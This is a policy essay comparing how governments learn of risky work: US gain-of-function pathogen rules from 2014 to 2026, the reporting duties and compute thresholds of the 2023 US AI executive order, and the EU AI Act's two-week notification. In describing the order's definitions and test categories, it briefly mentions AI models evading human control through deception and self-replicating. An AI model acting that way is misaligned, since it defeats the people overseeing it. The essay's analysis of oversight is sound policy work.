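In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for the work. H5N1 rarely infected people, but the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) puts the estimated death rate among those it did infect at about 60%. Supporters said the experiments showed which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared a laboratory accident, or that somebody would use the published results to make the virus.

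The government's biosecurity advisers took up the question only when the papers were ready for publication. They asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed their minds a few months later after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. The altered viruses already existed by the time officials debated the risk, so the government could influence little except the wording of the papers. Officials therefore wanted to hear about future experiments of this kind before anyone did them.

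### Fifteen agents and seven effects

A March 2012 policy required federal agencies to look for risky projects among the research they funded. A September 2014 policy added duties for the institutions that did the research. Both covered "dual use research of concern", which roughly means research whose results somebody could directly misuse to do serious harm to public health, farming or national security.

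The 2014 policy had a two-part trigger. The project had to involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, plague bacteria, botulinum toxin or highly pathogenic bird flu. Scientists also had to be able to reasonably anticipate at least one of seven effects:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccination against it, without a medical or agricultural justification
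- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating a listed agent that had been extinct or eradicated

Suppose a university virologist planned to study highly pathogenic bird flu and thought the work might change which animals the virus could infect. The virologist had to refer the project to the university's *institutional review entity*, a committee of at least five people, with an initial assessment of whether the work could produce any of the seven effects. The committee checked that assessment and then decided whether the project was dual use research of concern. The university had 30 days from the committee's review to notify the agency funding the project, even if the committee found one of the effects but no serious danger.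 If the project was of concern, the university had 90 days to send the agency a draft risk-mitigation plan. The agency then had 60 days to finalize the plan, so the whole process could take about five months from the committee's finding.

In *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives examples of what such plans contain. Researchers may have to redesign the experiment, add safety or security measures, or test whether existing treatments work against the altered agent.

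The list of agents kept the committees' workload manageable, but it left out many pathogens, including all coronaviruses. It also omitted mousepox, even though researchers had made a strain in 2001 that could defeat vaccines and existing immunity, raising fears that someone could do the same with smallpox. Listing mousepox would not have been enough to catch that experiment in advance, because the researchers were looking for a way to control mouse populations and did not expect the result. A duty based on anticipated effects cannot give early warning of unexpected results, and at best can require scientists to stop and report them as soon as they appear.

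### Review before funding

In October 2014, after unrelated safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about work it believed the pause covered. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals before funding them.

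The 2017 framework covered any "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" instead of listing specific agents. The term meant a pathogen that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease, and that researchers had made more transmissible or more virulent. If NIH reasonably anticipated that a proposal would create, transfer or use such a pathogen, it had to refer the proposal to a review group at HHS. The group weighed the risks and benefits and made a nonbinding recommendation, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. For a laboratory that depended on NIH money, this was much closer to licensing than to notification. According to the Congressional Research Service, HHS was the only department to set up such a process.

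In May 2024 the Biden administration merged the dual-use rules and the 2017 framework into one policy with two categories. Category 1 covered dual use research of concern, which the institution and the funding agency would oversee. It replaced the list of 15 with a much longer one that included every agent in the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Category 2 covered enhanced pandemic pathogens and could also require a review by the funding agency's parent department. The severity threshold for this category was lower than before, so a pathogen could now qualify if it was likely to cause "moderate to severe" disease.

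Under NIH's plan for carrying out the policy, researchers would flag their own projects and then work with their institution's committee to classify them. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) studied how biosafety staff interpreted the policy and found that many thought it was ambiguous.

### From reporting to a funding ban

On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". *Gain of function* means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, but the order was aimed at changes that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. It also gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

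Reason (2025) says the administration had already suspended that policy in January, while Gillum and colleagues say the government rescinded it. But the January memorandum told agencies to *consider* postponing rules that had not yet taken effect, and the May order called for a replacement without immediately repealing anything. The replacement came on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

In the meantime, the suspension mattered more than either policy. In June 2025 NIH began suspending projects and, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, told all award holders to review their own ongoing research. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects were on hold and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

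*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven research effects very similar to those in the 2014 policy, but applies them to any biological agent. If a project seeks one of these effects, or has a substantial risk of producing one, and could seriously harm society, the government will not fund it. If a project only could produce such an effect, a new independent body must first review it, normally within 90 days, to make sure it does not fall under the ban.

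For every proposal, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the research falls into either group, and the institution must certify the answer. If work under way turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Under the 2014 policy, institutions had 30 days. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose its current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The mousepox experiment showed the need for a reporting duty like the 24-hour rule, but the threat of losing all funding may also discourage scientists from examining odd results closely.

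The policy does not ban purely computational work, including using software to design new agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. The 2023 executive order on AI had addressed the software itself, setting a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

The new system was still incomplete in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, kept the flagged projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. The review body was due by October 18. One passage of the policy makes agency guidance due by November 17, but another gives agencies 180 days, until January 16, 2027. Institutions must also set up their committees by that January date. The suspension is to end only when both the guidance and the review body are in place.

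### What the auditors found

According to GAO, NIH had referred only four projects to HHS under the 2017 framework by July 2025. HHS found three acceptable for funding after changes, and the fourth received no money. Reason, however, says the reviewers let almost all projects proceed without modification. GAO's account is more convincing because it draws on HHS's published summary of each case.

NIH referred four projects, a small number compared with the 200 to 300 proposals and projects involving agents covered by the dual-use policies that it told GAO it supported each year. The gap does not prove that NIH missed anything, because most research on a dangerous pathogen does not make it more dangerous. NIH may have referred every project that qualified, or it may have read the definition narrowly.

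GAO's 2023 audit, *Public Health Preparedness*, concluded that the framework did not make clear how HHS reviewed and approved proposals, and that gaps in the policy could let risky research escape oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, GAO recommended that HHS write a standard for "reasonably anticipated", among other changes. Without one, two officials could read the same proposal and disagree about whether to refer it. HHS had not adopted the recommendation by December 2025.

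In January 2023, the HHS inspector general also published an audit of NIH's grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. According to *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research* (Fera, 2023), the inspector general's main message was that NIH needed to improve its oversight. NIH had decided that the research did not need HHS review, but it required EcoHealth to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as much as the original. A progress report containing such a result reached NIH nearly two years late, and the inspector general found that NIH had failed to follow up when the report was overdue. EcoHealth said that it had disclosed the result in an earlier report and that NIH's computer system had locked it out when it tried to file the later one.

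This condition was a precise capability trigger with a number that a laboratory could measure, but it did not produce a prompt response. This suggests that a clear threshold is of limited use if the agency does not notice when a report is missing.

It is much harder to tell whether the policies have prevented any harm. GAO found no source that definitively attributed an outbreak to this kind of research, although some raised the possibility that COVID-19 resulted from it. GAO also criticised HHS for sharing information about its risk reviews with other officials but not with the public. Outsiders therefore cannot see how many projects the reviews changed or stopped.

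### Following the money

Under these policies, a company that takes no federal money can do the same experiments without telling anyone. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that the private sector does a quarter of US research on human pathogens. Some of those companies receive federal grants, so the share outside the rules is probably smaller, but nobody has a good count.

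Defenders of the approach can reply that a president can attach conditions to grants without waiting for Congress, and that those conditions can also cover work the grants don't fund. The 2014 policy covered all of a federally funded institution's work with the 15 agents, whoever paid for it. The 2026 policy requires funded institutions to report each year on their privately funded work on potentially dangerous enhancements. The Federal Select Agent Program binds everyone by law, and its 2023 report lists 226 registered organisations.

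Making reporting a condition of federal funding works for universities, because nearly all of them want the money. But a private company that takes no federal money and enhances a pathogen outside the Select Agent Program has no duty to report under either system. The U.S. Government's policy states that stopping dangerous work at every American organisation would require new legislation. Extending the duty to private companies would cover this work in the United States, but some of the research might then move to countries with weaker rules.

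### Scientists judging their own work

Scientists have an interest in deciding that their experiments are safe, and funding agencies have a stake in the research they support. The magazine Reason objects that even the 2024 policy let agencies such as NIH decide which experiments qualified for tougher scrutiny. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest when they assess their own models, as they do under California's SB 53.

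The usual reply is that the people who designed an experiment understand it best, and that a central office could not study every proposal in the same detail. The institution's committee and the funding agency also check the scientist's answer, although the committee's members work for the institution that wants the grant.

The 2026 policy adds a more independent check, since the new review body may audit up to 25% of the proposals that scientists declare harmless each year. If it chose them at random, a false declaration would have at most a one-in-four chance of being audited. That could be a strong deterrent when the penalty is five years without federal funding. But the policy sets no minimum number of audits, so the body could audit none.

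An auditor also needs a standard for judging a forecast. The 2026 policy counts an effect as a potential outcome if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes effects that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This improves on the undefined "reasonably anticipated", but experts could still disagree about whether a 2% chance is trivial.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), calls the new policy a "single, clear standard", but scientists who have to apply it are less sure. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, told reporters that it could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research.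 The American Society for Microbiology warns, in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that halting such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

Vague wording does more damage under a ban than under a duty to notify. In 2015, a scientist who was unsure about an experiment could report it and, in most cases, expect to continue with a risk-mitigation plan. Under the 2026 policy, reporting the same experiment could end its funding, which gives scientists more reason to avoid the work or, if they are less honest, to call it harmless.

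## The 2023 US executive order on AI

The largest AI developers, unlike most universities, do not depend on federal grants. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from private companies.

The order introduced the first working compute threshold, according to LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Under the reporting duty in section 4.2, the Commerce Department surveyed AI companies once, in January 2024, and proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports that September. President Trump revoked the order before the system took effect.

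### What companies had to report

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, concerns "dual-use foundation models". It defines these as models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data), that have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in a wide range of contexts. They must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they do. The order's three examples of such tasks are making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many kinds of target, and evading human control through deception.

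A model can meet the definition even if it has safeguards. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents still counts if it has the underlying ability to answer them.

The order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring companies to supply information on three subjects "on an ongoing basis":

- current and planned training of these models, and how the company protects the training from sophisticated attackers
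- who owns and possesses the model weights, and how the company protects them from theft
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harmful things, and what the company has done to make the model safer

The duty also applied to companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" such a model, so the government could learn of a model before training began and before there was anything to test.

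The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had until late July 2024 to write guidelines for red-teaming. Until NIST issued them, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on four risks: helping non-state actors develop, acquire or use biological weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws; using software or tools to influence real or virtual events; and self-replication. This list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes. More seriously, the interim rule covered only tests a company had chosen to run, so a developer that never checked whether its model could help make a biological weapon had no result to report.

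Section 4.2 also covered large computing clusters, the groups of connected machines on which developers train models. Any company or individual that acquired, developed or possessed one had to report its location and total computing power. These reports would show officials who could train a very large model, including anyone who had not announced plans to.

Foreign developers can rent American computers, so the order also told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report and identify any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be useful for malicious hacking. For this part, Biden relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

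### The thresholds

A company can rarely be sure before training whether a model will meet the definition. The order therefore required Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. It also included interim figures to use until Commerce did so. Commerce's proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) changed some of the details.

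| | Interim threshold, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Clusters: peak speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 per second, "without sparsity" |
| Clusters: network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
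| Clusters: location | One data centre | No condition |

Both versions count integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching from one to the other.

Section 4.2 does not explain why the threshold was set at 10^26. LawAI notes that some scholars and AI companies had already supported some kind of compute threshold. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in September 2024 that the figure exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The threshold was evidently meant for the next generation of models.

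The order does not explain the biological threshold either, which is a thousand times lower. This threshold also fits the definition badly, because a model trained mostly on DNA or protein sequences is hardly trained on "broad data" and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The interim rule applied to "any model" above the thresholds, so the biological threshold probably took priority over the definition, but a company could have argued otherwise.

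The cluster threshold extended the duty to clusters that could train a model at the main threshold of 10^26 operations in less than a month. A cluster that runs at 10^20 operations per second takes 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform that many operations. At a more realistic 50% of peak speed, it takes about 23 days.

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in a number format commonly used for training, so it would take about 101,000 chips to reach the threshold. In September 2024, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had brought Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, online, as Fortune (2024) reported. Colossus was almost exactly at the threshold, and Musk expected to double its size within months. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which depends on "sparsity", a technique for skipping some multiplications by zero. The order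 did not say which speed to use, so a company could not be sure whether 60,000 H100s reached the threshold. The proposed rule resolved this by specifying the speed "without sparsity".

The order defined these models by their capabilities, but a company's duty to report depended on how much compute it used to train them. A company could therefore train a dangerous model with less compute and not have to report it.

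### The first requests to companies

BIS sent its mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at an event at Stanford's Hoover Institution that the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act in this way, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

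The duty already had opponents in Congress. In Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023), the Republican representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers objected that the order "moves us into a permission based approval process". Saif Khan, an adviser at Commerce, replied that it was "really just an information gathering exercise". Khan's description fits the text of Section 4.2, which requires reports but gives Commerce no power to stop a training run or block a release. McMorris Rodgers may have been more worried about what a later government would do with the reports, which the text does not address.

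### The proposed quarterly reports

The rule that BIS proposed on September 11, 2024 would have required a company to email the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations, or acquiring or building a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. The notices would have been due on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15. The rule would have bound US citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States.

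If a company decided in March to start a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in September, its April 15 notice would have to mention the run, because that notice covers plans up to October 15. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and 7 days to respond to requests for clarification, although it could ask for more time to clarify. BIS could have had its answers by early summer, before the run began.

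A company that decided on April 20 to train a model and started in May would not have to report the run until July 15, when training might be almost finished. Quarterly reports would be more likely to reveal a computing cluster before it was complete. Musk said Colossus took 122 days to build, which was remarkably fast but still longer than a quarter, so at least one reporting date would fall during construction.

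The schedule was much less suitable for alarming test results. If a developer found on January 20 that its model could break into well-defended networks, its next notice would be due on April 15, and it would then have 30 days to answer BIS's questions. Almost four months could pass before officials heard about the finding, unless BIS already had questions outstanding. The proposal had no equivalent of the 24-hour deadline the government later set for dangerous results in pathogen research.

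BIS would have had wide discretion over what to ask. Its questions had to cover the order's three subjects and a fourth that the proposal added, "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security. The proposal also said that the questions "may not be limited to" these topics. Its introduction attributes the fourth subject to section 4.2, which does not contain it. The proposal left out the order's requirement that red-teaming follow NIST guidance, so companies would have reported whatever tests they considered relevant.

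The order did not make clear whether fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. The proposed rule included them in its definition of training but did not specify whether to add together the compute used in separate stages. A developer whose initial training and reinforcement learning passed 10^26 operations only when combined would not have known whether it had to report.

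BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. A company that stopped training large models would have to confirm for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing to report.

The companies likely to be affected raised few objections. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) describes the comments that two of them sent to BIS. Anthropic asked for twice-yearly instead of quarterly reporting, more time to answer questions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to ask only for standardised information relevant to national security and to limit how it used the answers. Neither opposed mandatory reporting itself. Both had already promised to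 share similar information voluntarily, but under the rule BIS would have chosen the questions, and a company that refused to answer could have faced civil or criminal penalties.

The rule relied almost entirely on companies to report on themselves. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended a voluntary channel for employees and outside parties to report as well. That would have helped if staff knew of a test result that their employer had left out.

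### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The legal basis for the reports was section 705 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the president obtain information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act, including information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security, energy production, space and the protection of critical infrastructure.

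BIS therefore had to present AI safety as a matter of defence supply. It argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software would increasingly build large models into their products, so the government needed to know whether American companies were producing such models, whether the models worked reliably and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS justified collecting red-team results by saying that defence manufacturers had to prepare for adversaries using the models to develop weapons.

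Critics replied that Congress had never meant section 705 for this. Officials had mostly used it for one-off surveys of an industry, including one of artificial intelligence in 1994, whereas the new duty had no end date. An article in Lawfare describes Title VII, the part of the Act that contains section 705, as a "potpourri" of provisions that help administer the rest. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called the proposal an abuse of the Act and asked BIS to withdraw it.

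Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, makes the fullest case against the order. Section 705 allows the president to collect information only for the purposes of the Act, which Mehra takes to be securing goods and services needed for national defence. Presidents have used the Act for steel, minerals, vaccines and ventilators, all physical goods that were scarce or urgently needed, whereas AI was not scarce. Mehra concludes that the reports were really meant to help the government design future AI regulation. A court might also have applied the *major questions doctrine*, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political significance.

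Bullock answers that the Act's text matters more than custom. The Act does not require that a survey happen only once, and presidents of both parties have used it for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. Bullock concedes that critics can reasonably call the reporting duty bad policy, but thinks it is much harder to call it unlawful.

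Bullock's argument about repeated surveys is stronger than Mehra's. Some of Mehra's evidence is also weaker than it looks. Mehra says the order demanded reports to address discrimination, the labelling of AI content and job losses, but the passages quoted come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2, which required the reports, refers to national defence and critical infrastructure. The requirement also had little economic significance, since 5,000 hours of paperwork a year is very little for some of the richest companies in the world. And Mehra accepts that a president could probably use the Act to make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to protect against foreign adversaries, which is fairly close to what section 4.2 required.

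The critics have a stronger argument about purpose. Whether a model can copy itself is only loosely connected to the supply of military equipment, and a judge might have wanted a closer connection. No court ruled on the question. Bullock had pointed out that probably only the companies subject to the rule could sue, and they showed no sign of wanting to.

The Act was also poorly suited to a permanent duty because it is temporary. When Biden signed the order, the Act was due to expire in September 2025, according to LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. Congress later extended it to September 2026. A reporting system built on section 705 would have depended on Congress repeatedly renewing a much larger law that also contains far stronger powers. In February 2026 The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, discussed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat to use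 the Act against Anthropic. The blog said the threat probably concerned Title I, which lets the government direct what companies produce, and called this an enormous escalation from Biden's requests for information.

### Revocation

The public comment period for BIS's proposed reporting rule ended on October 11, 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy of the rule collected that November, still listed it as a proposal. Bullock had expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule soon unless the next administration scrapped it. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

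The proposal seems never to have become a final rule. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*, a page on a website that follows federal regulations, lists only the September 2024 proposal, with no final rule or notice of withdrawal. BIS apparently let it lapse without a formal announcement, so the quarterly duty never took effect.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left section 705 unchanged. BIS had planned to run the AI survey under a general approval it already held for surveys of American industry, and it asked to continue that approval in its 2025 *Agency Information Collection Activities*. The request was routine and does not show whether BIS planned to survey AI companies again. But it means a later president could have revived the survey without a new law, as long as the Act remained in force. In 2026 the government instead issued Executive Order 14409, which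 uses a classified threshold for cyber capabilities.

### What the government learned

BIS confirmed in September 2024 that it had collected information through the January survey. The public record does not show which companies received it, how many answered or what they disclosed. Section 705 prohibits the government from publishing such answers unless the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defence. That protection probably made companies more candid, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell whether the survey alerted officials to any dangerous capability.

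BIS published its estimate of "between zero and 15" companies more than seven months after sending the survey, and still did not confirm that any company had passed a threshold. Perhaps none had, or perhaps the bureau chose a range wide enough to reveal nothing. The survey also asked about planned models, so officials could have learned something useful from it in either case.

Public estimates suggest that few if any general-purpose models had passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, put OpenAI's GPT-4o at between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. Its range for the video model Sora Turbo was 10^24 to 10^26, which reached the threshold only at the very top. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a few weeks after the order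 was revoked.

Release dates are misleading here because the order covered training. In early January 2025, Musk announced that Grok-3 had completed its initial training with ten times the compute of Grok 2 (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*). If Epoch AI's estimate is right, Grok-3 had very probably passed 10^26 operations while the order was still in force. Other companies may have had models above the threshold that they never released. The estimates cannot rule this out because developers often keep their training compute secret, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) points out.

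At least one model passed the lower biological threshold well before the revocation. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, released the protein model ESM3 in June 2024 and said that training it took about 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold. BIS was still planning its separate survey for biological models three months later. No public record shows whether EvolutionaryScale reported ESM3 to the government, or whether xAI reported Grok-3.

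## The EU AI Act's two-week notification

The European Union's reporting duty is part of the AI Act, a permanent law made for AI. Since August 2, 2025, the act has required a company to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission's AI Office receives the notices, but it could not fine companies that ignored the rule until a year after the rule took effect.

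### High-impact capabilities

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act uses training compute as a proxy for high-impact capabilities, presuming that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

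High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Commission has no fixed level in mind and expects the threshold to change as models improve. A relative standard is odd for a rule about danger, because a model that can help somebody make a nerve agent in 2025 can still do so in 2028, even if better models exist by then.

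Read literally, the Act requires a developer to give notice whenever its model has high-impact capabilities, however the developer finds out. A company whose small model matched the best ones in tests would have to report it. The duty is narrower under the Commission's guidelines. Until the Commission adopts benchmarks or other indicators, they list only two triggers, both based on compute: crossing 10^25 FLOP, and heavily modifying a model already in the category. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree with them. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so it is unlikely to punish a company for following them.

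### When the two weeks begin

A provider, the Act's word for a company that puts a model on the market under its own name, must notify "without delay". The European Commission's *Article 52* sets the limit at two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". Companies have to reserve chips long before a large training run, so they usually know in advance that a model will meet the condition. Under the guidelines, they should estimate the total compute before the main training run begins and notify if the estimate is above the threshold.

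Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a company decides to train a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens of data. The standard formula puts the training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company must notify the Commission by March 15, even if training starts in May and ends in the autumn. Under the quarterly reporting that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, officials could have waited almost three months for the same information.

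A second company plans a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, so it has nothing to report. It must still keep track of its compute. If it decides in July to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, it knows that the total will reach 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Its two weeks to notify start with that decision, even though the added training has not been done yet.

The notice is short and gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, with an explanation of how the company estimated it. The company does not have to describe what the model can do, and could only guess at that if it notifies before training.

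A company also sends only one notice per model, because the Commission treats everything the company does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model's life. If the first company discovers in December that later training has taught its model to break into well-defended networks, Article 52 does not require a new notice. The duty requires early and prompt notice of the decision to train a large model, but it does not cover the discovery of a dangerous ability.

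### Contesting the classification

When a company notifies the Commission, it can also argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model will not be among the most advanced. The company must prove this with benchmark results or, if the model does not exist yet, with forecasts. The Commission also strongly advises the company to describe the model's architecture, training data, training techniques and expected use of tools. A company that contests its classification will therefore tell the Commission far more about the model than one that accepts it.

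The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, which matches the approach of the 2023 US order.

The company's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission intends to reject them, it must show the company a draft of the decision and hear its reply. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the company, but the company must notify again if the facts change substantially. These arguments should get easier to win as the frontier advances, because the Commission takes into account how far a model exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP was near the frontier in 2023 but is far behind it in late 2026.

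### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also put a model in the category, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, training data, compute, capability test results and number of users. In an FAQ on the Act, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

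Designation under Annex XIII is the only way a test result can bring a small model under the systemic-risk rules. It can also apply to models for reasons that have little to do with dangerous abilities. The annex's criteria include reach, so a fairly ordinary model could qualify if enough European businesses relied on it.

A company whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, and if the Commission refuses, the company must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission can also designate a model that passed 10^25 FLOP if the company didn't notify it. The duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, and the company may be fined for failing to notify.

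A model can be designated only if somebody notices it. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Scientific Panel had only recently held its first meeting by late July 2026, nearly a year after the notification duty began. The panel's alert procedure was therefore probably of little practical use for most of that year.

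### Modified models

The Commission treats a company that further trains somebody else's model as the provider of a new model if the further training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one is too, and the company must notify it.

If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the cutoff for further training is a third of that, 10^25. A company that uses 1.2 × 10^25 has to notify, and one that uses 8 × 10^24 does not. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the 10^25 threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24. This can be much stricter. If the original took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that knows the figure may use up to 3 × 10^25 without notifying, nine times as much as one that does not.

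The Commission concedes that few modifications currently use this much compute. It reasons that a change this large is likely to alter the model's risks in ways the original developer could not foresee. But removing the safeguards from a model with published weights takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, so a company that did this would have nothing to report under Article 52.

### What follows the notice

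The classification brings four continuing duties under Article 55 (full text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). The company must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from developing the model. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

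Article 55 is brief, and most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that independent experts prepared the Code to help companies comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to send the AI Office a *framework*, which describes how they manage risk across all their models, and a *Model Report*, which explains why they think a particular model is safe enough to release.

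The deadlines in the table are those in the Act and in the Code as published in July 2025.

| Document | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Article 52 notice | Two weeks after the company knows the model will pass the threshold |
| Framework | Complete within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release; sent to the AI Office within five business days of completion |
| Model Report | Sent by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
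| Updated Model Report | Sent within five business days of completion |

The framework must define tiers of risk, some based on what a model can do, and set out the safeguards each tier requires. The company must also estimate in it when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. A company might write that it expects to build a model capable of automating attacks on hardened networks within nine months. This forecast is the closest thing in the EU system to an early warning about a particular ability.

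The more detailed Model Report describes the model's abilities and behaviour, gives the evaluation results, lists the safeguards and includes any reports from outside testers. It must also state the conditions under which the company's case for release would no longer hold. Companies must update the report if they have reason to think that case has weakened, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models.

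The Commission therefore learns a model's size months ahead but may not see its test results until the day the public can use it. Officials who wanted time to repair vulnerable systems would need those results before release. They can ask for them, since the AI Office encourages companies to cooperate informally during training and expects "proactive reporting" from providers of models with systemic risk. But neither the Act nor the Code sets a deadline for reporting an alarming test result on an unreleased model.

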